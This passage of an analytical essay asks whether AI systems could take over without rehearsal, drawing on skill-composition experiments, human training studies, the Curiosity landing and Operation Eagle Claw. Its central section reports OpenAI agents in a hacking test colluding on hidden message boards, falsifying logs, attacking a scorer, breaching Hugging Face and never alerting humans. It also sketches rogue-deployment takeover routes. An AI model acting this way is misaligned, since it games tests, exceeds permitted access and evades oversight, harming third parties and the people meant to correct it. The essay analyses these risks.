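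Training on whole sequences therefore taught models the individual skills much better than training on individual skills taught them to carry out whole sequences. This counts against the strong form of the decomposition reply, because an AI system could not practice a whole takeover. The result is compatible with the weaker form, since software agents already train on long sequences of actions. But He and colleagues also tested the sequence-trained models on related tasks that required unfamiliar skills, and those models improved only modestly.

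Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found that even rewarding a model for combining skills may not teach it to combine them. They taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to do arithmetic in an unfamiliar notation, then used reinforcement learning on problems that chained three to five parts. The model improved substantially if its earlier training had included some two-part problems, but did not improve at all if that training had covered only the separate kinds of problem.

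Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with the string experiment. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with three or more parts, which may have left their model with no successes to learn from. Model size could also explain the difference, since the model in the string experiment was more than five times larger.

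A pretrained model in these experiments may have already seen the supposedly new combinations in its training data. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this problem by using a model whose pretraining data was fully known and consisted of chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. After reinforcement learning that scored only whether the final answer was right, the model solved withheld problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with many more attempts. So reinforcement learning can do more than bring out combinations a model has already seen, although this model did see the simple rules in chains during pretraining.

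### Why hand-offs fail

Robotics researchers explain that separately learned skills can fail in sequence because the first skill leaves the robot in a state the second never encountered in training. Suppose a robot arm is learning to assemble a table, with one policy (a trained program that chooses the arm's movements) for attaching the first leg and another for the second. Each policy practices from a tidy arrangement of parts. When the robot runs them in sequence, the first policy may attach its leg correctly but leave the tabletop slightly rotated and the arm in an odd position. The second policy then fails because it has never started from that position, even though both policies pass their own tests.

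One remedy is to train the second policy from a wider range of starting positions. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, point out that this range has to keep growing as the chain gets longer, because each policy adds variation in finishing positions. They also trained each policy to finish in positions that suit the next one. Their method succeeded on two furniture-assembly tasks where earlier ways of chaining skills had failed.

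The same thing can happen in an office. An AI system might have practiced renting servers mainly for established firms. In the plan to secure its own computing power, it would always be renting them for a company that is a few days old and has no payment history. An excellent score on the separate test of renting servers could therefore be a poor guide to how well it would do this step in the plan. In the chain model, p is high and h is low.

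He and colleagues turned this idea into an upper limit on how often a composed task fails:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single steps during practice. C is a coverage factor, which is large when the composed task often produces situations that were rare during practice. If the situations in a ten-step task occur in the same proportions as during practice, C is 10, and an error rate of 1 percent guarantees a failure rate of at most 10 percent.

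Suppose one awkward situation made up only 2 percent of practice, and the model gets it wrong half the time and everything else right. Its error rate in practice is still 1 percent. If the situation comes up twice in every ten-step task, C is 100 and the formula guarantees nothing. The model would fail 75 percent of these tasks if the two occasions are independent. When several lines of work have to merge, practice on single steps may not include the situation at all, and then even a perfect practice record doesn't guarantee any level of success on the full task.

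Training on hand-offs can fix much of this. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that a model had to solve the first and use its answer in the second. The researchers then tested models on chains of three, longer than any in that training. Compared with reinforcement learning on the original separate problems, training on pairs raised accuracy from 40 to 69 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters, 46 to 74 percent for 8 billion, 70 to 80 percent for 14 billion, and 58 to 78 percent for 30 billion.

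Models that had received reinforcement learning only on separate problems (the lower figure in each pair) still solved 40 to 70 percent of the three-problem chains, far above the near-zero scores in the string experiment. Pretraining text already contains many worked mathematical solutions that carry a result from one step to the next, so these models had probably practiced such hand-offs before the experiment began. This resembles the "turn left" result, where practice in other contexts made up for practice that the researchers had withheld. A takeover would require both familiar and unfamiliar hand-offs. Many business texts describe companies opening bank accounts, but far fewer describe what to do with an account once a fraud investigator has started watching it.

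### Short tasks without an opponent

The models in these experiments are small, with at most 30 billion parameters in the studies of reinforcement learning, so leading models can probably combine skills better than these results suggest. Zhao and colleagues note that GPT-4 could combine five language skills reasonably well without the training they gave other models, while the smaller Llama-2-70B struggled with three. A failure in a model with 1.5 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

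The tasks are much easier than a takeover in other ways. The longest sequences He and colleagues tested had about 30 operations, and Yuan and colleagues stopped at eight functions. In both experiments, the prompt told the model which skills to use and in what order. The researchers had also divided the task into parts beforehand and made sure the model knew how to do each one. An AI system planning a takeover would have to identify the parts itself, and might not discover that it lacked a skill until it needed it.

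Countdown comes closer to testing integration, because the player has to choose the operations and their order. But the numbers stay the same while the player thinks, and a wrong guess doesn't make the next one harder, whereas a wrong guess with a bank could make the bank suspicious and the next attempt harder.

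## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents worked together for days and broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability at the time. They were far stronger than the models in the laboratory experiments.

Most of what is publicly known comes from two reports published on August 26. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and a copy of the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period and includes more about how the company had trained the models.

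### From a test to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each one names a program and a security flaw in it, and the agent must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters. Starting on July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some for several days. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in its own container, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

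Many of the tasks were impossible because the named flaw did not give an attacker enough access to reach the string. ExploitGym puts the share at about 30 to 40 percent. OpenAI found that 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any model. OpenAI had trained the main model in the test to be highly persistent, so agents with impossible tasks kept looking for other ways to pass.

On July 8, one of these agents discovered it could leave messages in a service the agents shared for installing software, and it asked for help. More than 50 agents joined this message board within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among the unsolved 198. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly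 available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that an automated reviewer would check the records of their actions and reject any answer obtained improperly. They started several projects to get past this reviewer. Some agents tried to falsify the records, some to interfere with the scoring program, and others to replace the impossible tasks with easier ones.

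The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project to learn more about the scoring. When an agent found a weakness in the company's systems on July 11, hundreds of others dropped their own work to join, and about 700 eventually took part. According to OpenAI, the agents went from a first foothold to administrator-level access on several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in less than 13 hours. They also copied four private code repositories.

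Early on July 12, most of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, but they think an outside process shut the agents down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 and announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. OpenAI did not realize until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

### Which subskills appeared

The agents were good at hacking. They found previously unknown flaws and used them against companies with working defenses, which goes further than completing an attack on a simulated network without defenders.

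They also built a lot of software. They wrote scripts that split large files into thousands of short messages and then reassembled the files. They set up monitoring that recorded when their containers restarted, and made solvable versions of many of the programs in the test.

The agents also used persuasion, mostly on one another. Some experiments on the scoring program could help only other agents, because the agent running one had to risk failing its own task. A coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and urged them to volunteer. When one volunteer tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, another agent told it that the result would save hundreds of others and asked it to honor its commitment. The volunteer seems to have gone ahead. The agent that had first proposed such experiments backed out of its own because it calculated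 that the risk was too high.

The recruitment in this attack is poor evidence that an AI system could recruit people. Most of the recruits ran on the same model as the recruiter, had a similar task, and often expected to fail anyway. A human employee would have different interests and much more to lose.

The attack did not involve sustained persuasion of people. Some agents asked for access to private data on Hugging Face, and a few got it. One agent considered emailing the owner of a dataset, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent complied. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* had raised the question of whether the AI would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest route. The veto suggests that, in at least one case, agents willing to break into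 the company's servers were reluctant to manipulate people, but it doesn't show whether they would have been good at it.

The agents got computing resources by breaking into someone else's rented cloud environment, which they used as a base with better internet access. Attempts to get resources by ordinary means went badly. For example, agents tried to open Hugging Face accounts, and Wijk and colleagues relay OpenAI's statement that it saw no attempt succeed. Models had similar trouble with the identity checks in RepliBench.

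Neither report describes any fundraising. The investigators searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behavior, but fundraising was not one of them, so they could have missed a minor attempt. The agents had little use for money, since they could break into other people's computers instead of renting their own. Hacking made up for weakness in procurement and fundraising, but only for the few days before Hugging Face noticed. A takeover that depended on stolen resources would have to keep them for much longer.

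### How the agents organized themselves

About ten hours after the board started, a new agent joined with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. It asked for the founder's notes, and the founder sent a file with its findings, its unfinished projects and the main remaining problem. The two agents had never worked together, but the hand-off succeeded, and the newcomer used the file to skip an inspection that had already been done.

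The newcomer became the main coordinator. It wrote that it should build a way to delegate and "not own everything", then sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received an assignment often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. During the attack on Hugging Face, other agents took over as coordinators and assigned the rest to separate "lanes", with each group working on a different part of the company's systems.

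Rules developed for the resources the agents shared. Each resource had an owner, and agents could call a hold on it or veto another agent's plan. In one case, a team had stored a modified program where only its owner was supposed to change it. The program disappeared while the owner was not responding. A teammate had a backup but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what another agent had done in a similar emergency, announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the program when nobody did. The owner later thanked it. This was integration on a small scale, because the teammate weighed two risks, chose its timing and gave others a chance to react.

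Other conventions spread by imitation. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox on the board never received a message in it. A second agent had the same idea about five hours later, others copied the second agent, and one mailbox eventually held 124 entries. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically, and 19 of them sent 429 signed messages that day. The agents probably made these improvements by reasoning and reading the board, without further training.

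None of the agents alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. A conspiracy of 1,200 people would probably have included an informer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that the attack was a wake-up call because of this cooperation, which people have historically been very bad at. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, since nearly all the agents ran on one model and most had the same goal. But a takeover by many copies of one system would have the same advantage.

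The evidence for this coordination is weaker because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did most of the analysis. The investigators relied on it because nobody could read so many transcripts in six days, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Cotra recalled that the investigators could not tell at first whether the holds and vetoes did anything or were just "play-acting", but became convinced during their last visit, when they could trace projects from one agent to the next.

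The two reports also seem to disagree about the falsified records. OpenAI found no tampering that affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Most were small and obvious tests. The two reports may be referring to different logs.

### How much of it the agents had practiced

The agents did something complicated that nobody had trained them to do, but they had more relevant practice than this suggests. The attack is therefore a weaker answer to the rehearsal objection than it can seem.

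On May 12, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the shared software service asking whether any other agent had it. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own. The internal research model was in training while these early message boards existed. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool, and later concluded that the habit of collaborating had probably spread from that tool to improvised channels. Training then reinforced the habit, because agents that used such channels sometimes earned a reward. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, became much more frequent.

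One researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that agents had in some cases been trained to collaborate, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the board. The investigators could not check this within the scope of their work.

The table compares the main parts of the incident with the earlier practice that OpenAI describes.

| Part of the incident | Earlier practice |
|---|---|
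| Leaving messages for agents with other tasks | Yes, in training from May, with occasional rewards |
| Dividing work among agents | Yes, in training, with an official tool and a few agents at a time |
| Looking for a way around a blocked task | Yes, in training, with rewards in some cases |
| Using Hugging Face without permission | Yes, on a small scale in May |
| Breaking into the shared software service | Yes, in ExploitGym runs from late June |
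| Coordinators who direct hundreds of agents | None described |
| Holds, vetoes and owners for shared resources | None described |
| An attack lasting days on another company's main systems | None described |

The agents had therefore practiced most of the skills the attack required and some simple ways of combining them. The large organization and its rules seem to have been new, although the agents may have based both on pretraining text, which has many examples of people managing shared projects. Small models trained to combine two string functions could later combine three or four, and the agents may have generalized in a similar way on a much larger scale.

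This is a problem for the strong form of the decomposition reply, which depends on practice at separate skills being enough, and at least as much of a problem for the skeptic. The agents got practice at running secret message boards as a by-product of training for persistence and teamwork, though nobody at OpenAI set out to teach them this. Customers want persistence and teamwork, and companies will go on providing them. The third premise of the rehearsal objection, that nothing AI systems practice works as well as practice at takeover, looks weaker if ordinary training also provides practice at organizing.

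A cleaner test would be to train two versions of the same model, one with access to improvised message boards and one without, and give both the same impossible tasks. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much the early message boards contributed.

### Where the coordination failed

The agents' rules did not always work. One agent announced a plan with unusually high stakes and said it would proceed unless somebody vetoed it, but it allowed only about 40 seconds. Nobody answered in time, so it proceeded. Another agent had called a hold on some shared code, then found that somebody had changed it anyway and that its own next job would have run the wrong program. The main coordinator complained about too much duplicated work.

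The agents were also overconfident forecasters. Their containers sometimes restarted, and several projects depended on knowing when. After a handful of restarts, one agent declared that they were periodic, predicted the time of the next one and told a team to get ready, but the prediction was wrong. The agents built the monitoring system that recorded restarts properly only after larger waves of them around midnight on July 11 caught the agents unprepared.

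The agents' most wasteful mistake was trying to deceive a reviewer that OpenAI had never switched on for the scoring. They could have passed by submitting the answers they had worked out in the first few hours. Instead, most of the activity on the board over the next two days, and much of the effort behind the attack on Hugging Face, went into getting past the inactive reviewer.

The belief was reasonable at first, because the agents had taken it from the test's paper. It was hard to correct because submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so no agent could submit, see its score and tell the others. Some volunteers tried to send information back after submitting, but the investigators found none that had settled the question by July 13. An AI system attempting a takeover would often have the same difficulty correcting its beliefs about a bank or a police force.

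Using more agents did not solve the problem, because over a thousand of them shared the mistaken belief, much as the two agents in Anthropic's shop had shared blind spots. Wijk and colleagues say the group achieved results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even over a long run. But they found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents pursue their goal and how much distracted them from it.

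The incident offers little evidence about how the agents would have handled people trying to stop them. The agents often got around automatic blocks, but when Hugging Face revoked their access on July 13, one agent concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. The revocation was not a fair test of how the agents would respond to human intervention, because the eleven most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped running the day before.

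Before that, the agents' noisy behavior had had few consequences for them. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in an earlier ExploitGym run. The staff on call traced it to agents using a message board but advised that the run could continue. A week later, agents overloaded the shared service until it failed. Responders took it offline and fixed the weakness they had found, but the leaders responsible for such incidents did not understand the significance of the message board, and testing resumed on July 7. In the chain model, this corresponds to a low q, the chance that somebody notices a failure and ends the attempt.

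A skeptic can reasonably say that the agents succeeded against defenders who were paying little attention. A supporter of the decomposition reply can answer that these were real defenders at a leading AI company. Both also have to account for OpenAI's response. Once it understood what had happened, it stopped the ExploitGym runs, and by July 25 it had ended all use and training of the research model. The failed attempt put people on guard, as *The bullseye framework* predicted.

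### Whether this was halfway to a takeover

Two days after the reports appeared, Cotra (2026) wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier. In a typical earlier case, a single agent edited the tests that graded its work or looked at an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents ran projects that continued after individual agents had stopped, and some agents sacrificed their own chances to help the group.

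Cotra based the judgment on how worrying the agents' motives were and on what they had achieved in pursuing them. When readers asked for more explanation, Cotra pointed to changes in the scale of the misbehavior, the agents' deceptiveness and cooperation with each other, and the ambition and time span of their goals. In Cotra's view, another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a rogue deployment, a group of copies that keeps running inside an AI company without the company's knowledge.

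Cotra expected agents to be capable of this kind of rogue deployment within about six months. The rogue agents could then recruit newer and stronger models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed over more of its work, they could gain control of the company and the AI systems it built next. If governments and armed forces had come to depend on those systems by then, the agents might be able to seize power. The six-month forecast covers only the rogue deployment.

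This route would need few of the subskills that were missing in July, at least at first. An AI company already has money, computers and staff who rely on its models, so agents inside it could make a lot of progress through hacking, software engineering and coordination. Events after July 13 make the early steps more plausible. OpenAI reports that on July 19, agents gained administrator access to a cluster in its own research systems. Agents running on a different internal model also found material the earlier group left behind and used it to regain control of the shared software service. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents seemed to have made a lot of noise and that OpenAI shut them down fairly quickly.

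The argument is weaker on hiding. Cotra conceded that the agents had not tried hard to be stealthy, but thought they easily could have if they had wanted to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer. The incident does not show this, because the investigators found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. The agents therefore barely practiced or demonstrated this skill, though they stayed unrecognized for days without making much effort to hide.

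OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In its later experiments, the ordinary instructions and software that it uses for ChatGPT made agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym. But OpenAI's own account includes message boards in May, June and July, and Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised boards among other companies' agents, so the incident may be less of an outlier than OpenAI suggests. The reduction also concerns how often agents attempt break-ins, and is little evidence of how well they would do if they tried.

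Before either report was published, a reader raised another objection in a comment on Redwood Research's blog. The reader argued that the incident showed extreme pursuit of a goal in one hacking test but did not establish a lasting drive for power. The later evidence partly supports this. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment found that 97 wanted information about the scoring. However, 66 also showed a broader interest in getting infrastructure or login details that the group could share, which is a kind of power, although they sought it in order to pass a test.

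Motives matter a great deal for whether AI systems will attempt a takeover, but less for whether they could carry one out. A fraction such as "50 percent" suggests a single distance to takeover, but Cotra's reasons are mainly about motives and scale. Someone could accept that the agents had moved halfway toward behaving like a system seeking control and still think the agents lacked most of the skill they would need against governments that knew about them.

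## Human part-by-part training and missions that could not be rehearsed

Nobody can rerun the Hugging Face attack with agents that had practiced less, but psychologists have compared ways of practicing in people for decades. They train one group on the parts of a task and another on the whole, much as researchers later did with small language models. People have also attempted large missions that they could not rehearse in full, and two of these, a Mars landing and a hostage rescue, are unusually well documented.

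### When the parts depend on one another

In 1963 the psychologists James Naylor and George Briggs proposed that whether it is better to practice a task whole or in parts depends on the task's complexity, meaning how hard each part is by itself, and on what they called its organization, meaning how much the parts depend on one another. If the parts are closely connected, practicing the whole task should work better, and its advantage should grow as the parts get harder. If the parts are nearly independent, greater difficulty should favor practicing them separately.

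For example, a learner driver has to release the clutch while pressing the accelerator, and the right pressure on one pedal depends on what the other foot is doing. Practicing each pedal alone would teach the driver very little about pulling away from a curb. Changing a tire has almost nothing to do with using the pedals, so the driver could learn it separately.

A takeover would include some tasks that are largely independent and others that are closely connected. An AI system could write a company's software without considering the company's suppliers, but what it tells a bank has to be consistent with what it has told investors and with any traces its hacking has left. Under the Naylor-Briggs hypothesis, practicing the parts separately should prepare the system well for writing the software but poorly for dealing with the bank.

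### Space Fortress

Researchers built the video game Space Fortress in the 1980s to study how people learn difficult skills. The player steers a drifting ship with no brakes and shoots at a fortress in the middle of the screen, while telling hostile mines from friendly ones and watching for bonus symbols. These jobs compete for attention, so the hypothesis seems to imply that practicing the whole game works better than practicing its parts.

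Mane, Adams and Donchin (1989), in *Adaptive and Part-Whole Training in the Acquisition of a Complex Perceptual-Motor Skill*, found the opposite. They compared a group that trained on parts of the game, two groups whose training adapted the game's speed, and a control group. The part-trained players did best. One adaptive group beat the control group and the other only matched it, perhaps because learning the slow game interfered with playing the fast one. *The Training of Complex Task Performance* (1989) notes that earlier research had also found that two ways of training on parts of the game helped.

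Part training gives players a hint about which skills matter, and this may explain some of its success. Players who practiced the whole game were sometimes left unsupervised, as the 40 students in Foss et al. (1989) were for ten sessions. The hint is valuable because the component skills critical to a whole task are difficult to identify, as Goettl and Shute (1996) point out. Researchers can try several ways of dividing a game into skills, but nobody can check whether the five subskills are the right division of a takeover.

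The result also supports the decomposition reply less than it seems to. In part-whole training, the method that worked best, players practiced the parts before moving on to the complete game, and practicing the parts made them better at learning the whole. An AI system that gets only one attempt at a takeover would have no chance to practice the whole first.

### Parts in sequence and parts at once

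A 2013 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Christopher Wickens pooled 22 studies of part practice, which contained 65 comparisons with whole practice. Plott, McDermott and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance*, give the results as a transfer ratio:

TR = (performance of the part-trained group on the whole task) / (performance of the whole-trained group)

A ratio of 1 means that the two methods work equally well. The overall ratio was 0.87, so part practice was 13 percent less effective. The ratio was 0.71 when people had to perform the parts at the same time, but the two methods worked equally well when people performed the parts one after another.

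Plott and colleagues favor the explanation that people who practice parts separately never learn to divide their time between them, as a driver must when scanning for hazards while steering. Some support comes from variable-priority training, in which people always perform the whole task but concentrate on a different part each time. It beat ordinary whole-task training by 27 percent.

The averages are less precise than they look, because the analysis treated several comparisons from the same study as independent. They also fit the Naylor-Briggs hypothesis only in part. Part practice was less of a disadvantage on difficult tasks (0.83) than on easier ones (0.60), whereas Naylor and Briggs expected difficulty to increase the disadvantage when the parts are closely connected. The pooled figures don't separate tasks by both difficulty and how closely the parts are connected, so they can't settle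 this.

The finding about sequences supports the decomposition reply. Earning money, registering a company and renting servers come one after another, and people lose nothing by learning such steps separately. But an AI system would have to stay hidden during every other step, and it would have to watch several institutions at once for signs of suspicion. The human evidence predicts the largest penalty from separate practice for these two tasks. Variable-priority training would not remove that penalty, because that method requires practicing the whole task.

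A takeover would also be harder than anything an AI system had practiced. The same research program examined training that prevents beginners' mistakes, for instance by locking some software features. People trained this way did 56 percent better than others on tasks close to the training, but 9 percent worse on more complex ones. This method differs from part practice, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a benefit measured on familiar tasks may not carry over to harder ones.

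### Curiosity: a landing that nobody could test in full

NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars on August 5, 2012. At about 900 kilograms, it was too heavy for the airbags that had cushioned earlier rovers, so engineers designed a new kind of landing. A heat shield, a parachute and rockets slowed the spacecraft in turn. Then a hovering stage, the sky crane, lowered the rover on nylon tethers. The landing took seven minutes, and a radio signal took about twice as long to reach Earth, so the spacecraft had to land without help.

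Way explains in *Preliminary Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* that differences in atmosphere and gravity make a complete landing test impossible on Earth. According to *For NASA's Huge Mars Rover, Stakes High for Landing Success*, Richard Cook, one of the project's managers, said before the landing that it would be the first time they had "done the whole thing end-to-end".

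The engineers could still imitate one stage at a time. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) mounted a copy of the landing radar on a helicopter and lowered a mock rover beneath it to find out how the dangling rover would affect the radar's speed readings (JPL, *Test at NASA Dryden of Radar System for Next Mars Landing*). In 2011 JPL put the radar on a fighter jet, which dived toward a dry lake bed to simulate the parachute descent. Engineers also built a second rover for testing and used it in a drop test of the sky crane (JPL, *Landing System Drop Test*, 2011).

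The most valuable component test was probably one that the planned heat shield material failed. The material had worked on every earlier Mars mission since the Viking landers of the 1970s, but in June 2007 it dissolved in one of the final tests (Cohen, 2013). The team switched to another material that had flown on the Stardust probe and that a different NASA project had already studied in depth. The engineers discovered the problem on the ground because they could reproduce the new conditions under which the original material failed.

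Component tests could not show how the stages would work together, so NASA relied on a simulation of the entire landing. It tracked 14 separate bodies, including the parachute and the rover, and each run drew random values for 682 uncertain quantities, such as the state of the atmosphere. The team ran more than two million simulated landings before the real one. Curiosity landed 2.4 kilometers from its target, well inside the predicted area. The mission is a poor example of success from practicing the parts alone, because the team had practiced the whole landing many times, though only in simulation.

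The simulation also missed a slight error in the value that the navigation software assumed for Martian gravity. Engineers worried that the radar might lock on to the rover hanging below the spacecraft, so the spacecraft stopped using four of its six radar beams once the rover was on its tethers. The remaining two could not measure vertical speed well enough by themselves, so the software also relied on the assumed gravity value. As a result, the rover descended about 0.1 meters per second more slowly than the intended 0.75. Way notes that an equal error in the other direction could have brought the speed to the limit of 0.85 or beyond, putting a heavy load on the rover's wheels and suspension.

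This was a fault in how the parts fit together. A sensible precaution for the radar had made the landing depend on the gravity model, and nobody fully appreciated how sensitive the landing had become to it. The engineers ran millions of simulated landings, but the simulation used a simpler gravity model than the best one available, and they still needed some luck.

According to Cohen, the team also assembled skeptical veterans of Viking, Apollo and other programs, listened to their doubts, and returned a year later with answers, repeating this until the skeptics were satisfied. An AI system planning a takeover could not consult outside experts so openly.

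Curiosity is also a success picked out from many failures. Scientific American's *Sky Crane*, written before the landing, reports that two thirds of all landers sent to Mars had crashed or lost contact with Earth. Many of them failed despite careful work on parts and simulations.

### Eagle Claw: a rescue that secrecy kept from being rehearsed

In April 1980 the United States tried to rescue the Americans whom Iranian militants were holding in Tehran, in a mission called Operation Eagle Claw. Eight helicopters were to fly nearly 600 nautical miles from an aircraft carrier to a site called Desert One. There they would meet C-130 transport planes, refuel and pick up the rescue force. The commanders had decided that the mission needed at least six working helicopters to continue from there.

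Only five helicopters were fit to continue. One crew had landed and abandoned its helicopter after a warning of rotor blade failure. Another turned back when its instruments failed in a dust cloud. A third helicopter reached Desert One with a broken hydraulic pump. The commanders called off the mission, and during the withdrawal a helicopter collided with a C-130, killing eight men.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), usually called the Holloway report, found that the units had trained at sites far apart. Parts of the force practiced each segment of the plan together, but the entire force never practiced the final version. The last exercise for Desert One used two C-130s and four helicopters. After joint exercises, some C-130 crews flew straight home and sent in their comments instead of discussing problems with the helicopter crews.

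The planners did not hold a full rehearsal because it would have brought more people and aircraft together and might have given the plan away. According to the rehearsal objection, an AI system would face the same dilemma. Secrecy also kept the planners from appointing independent reviewers, so they mostly criticized their own work.

The lack of rehearsal was obvious at Desert One. Engines drowned out voices, nobody could find a command post in the dark, and some helicopter pilots did not know who was giving them orders. The reviewers thought a full rehearsal would probably have exposed these weaknesses. William Odom, a White House security adviser, judged the problem more serious than they did. He pointed out in his *Comments on the Holloway Special Operations Review Group* that the commander at the site got the job too late to plan or rehearse it.

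However, the confusion did not cause the mission to be called off. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's report lists helicopter failures and poor visibility as the direct causes, and concludes that better command at Desert One would not have changed the outcome. A rehearsal in the American desert could not have fixed a pump that failed in Iran, but more helicopters might have allowed the mission to continue. If each helicopter had an independent 80 percent chance of arriving fit to continue, the chance of having at least six would be about 80 percent with eight helicopters and about 97 percent with ten. The second figure is optimistic because dust can affect every helicopter at once. Still, the reviewers also concluded that a planner free of constraints would have wanted at least ten, and secrecy was one reason the mission had fewer.

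The equipment and weather failures were also partly failures to pass on information. Weather specialists had listed how often suspended dust occurred along the route, but they never spoke to the pilots directly, and the dust surprised the pilots. The pilot who turned back was about 25 minutes from clear air and later said he would probably have continued if he had known. The crew of the lead C-130 knew but did not tell him because the force was keeping radio silence.

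The rotor warning had also come up in training, but nobody had researched it for the crews. It indicates a possible crack in a blade spar, yet no helicopter of this type had ever had one in more than 38,000 flying hours. The crew might have flown on if they had known this. Each of these hand-offs failed even though the people on both sides were good at their jobs.

The reviewers unanimously concluded that no single action had caused the failure and that no set of changes could have guaranteed success. Because the force never reached Tehran, they could not judge how much the missing rehearsal would have mattered there.

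### What made the two missions different

Curiosity's landing was easier to model than Eagle Claw because the laws of physics are the same in every simulated landing and Mars does not react to a spacecraft's plans. Eagle Claw's planners had a much poorer model of the Iranian desert, where few people had ever recorded the weather. Curiosity's designers also had years to agree on what the spacecraft would do, and software then carried it out, whereas the separate crews in Iran had to adjust to each other in the dark within minutes.

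Eagle Claw's opponents did not know it was happening, so they did nothing to stop it. But the need to hide from them discouraged rehearsal, outside review, radio calls and extra helicopters. Secrecy can therefore do a lot of damage to a plan even if the opponent never discovers it. An AI system attempting a takeover would face much the same problem, even if people suspected nothing.

The table compares the five subskills with the two missions. The subskill entries are rough judgments based on the tests and experiments described earlier.

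| | How well can a simulation model it? | Must people or agents coordinate under surprise? | Does anyone oppose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Well, with small errors | Hardly at all during the landing | No |
| Eagle Claw | Poorly for weather | Yes, across several units | Not in the event, but the threat shaped the plan |
| Software engineering | Very well | Seldom | Usually not |
| Hacking | Well for software, poorly for defenders' decisions | When defenders respond | Yes |
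| Persuasion | Partly for short conversations, poorly for months of trust | Often, but with one person at a time | Sometimes; the person may report it |
| Fundraising | Poorly | When investors or banks ask questions | Partly, through checks for fraud |
| Procurement | Fairly well for prices, poorly for identity checks | Often, with late or dishonest suppliers | Partly, by sellers and banks |

Software engineering is the most like Curiosity, and the technical side of hacking comes close. Simulated practice can cover most of what matters for these skills. Recruitment, large-scale fundraising and procurement under a false identity are closer to Eagle Claw. A subskill can also become more like Eagle Claw when its purpose changes. Renting a server is routine for an honest company, but an AI system doing it secretly has to account for who else will hear of it.

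### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The strongest human evidence against part practice concerns tasks done at the same time. Much of the penalty in those tasks probably comes from limits on attention and working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. A language model can keep a long written record in its context window, and an AI system can give each job to a separate copy, so the 29 percent penalty may be much smaller for an AI system, or absent. But AI agents can be overloaded too, as Vendo was by dozens of simultaneous orders.

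Fatigue is another difference. Eagle Claw's pilots flew for hours in night-vision goggles, including about two hours in dust. A model does not get tired, though it can make more errors as a task gets longer.

The amount of practice also differs, since people in training studies usually practice for hours or days, while a model may make millions of attempts at related tasks. This difference does not clearly favor part practice. Plott and colleagues found modest evidence that part practice hurts experienced trainees more than beginners. By one measure, the experienced trainees' loss was almost four times as large, although the transfer ratio was the same for both groups.

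Copies of one model also begin with the same knowledge. If the dust table had been in their training data, every copy flying a helicopter could have known about it without meeting the weather specialists. But the copies would still have to tell each other what they discovered during the mission. Someone would have had to tell the copy that was about to turn back that the air was clear at Desert One, and a message could give the mission away to anyone listening. Shared knowledge can also be wrong for every copy at once. Eagle Claw's crews made different mistakes, whereas more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents spent days trying to deceive the same inactive reviewer.

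## Whether combining the skills needs practice of its own

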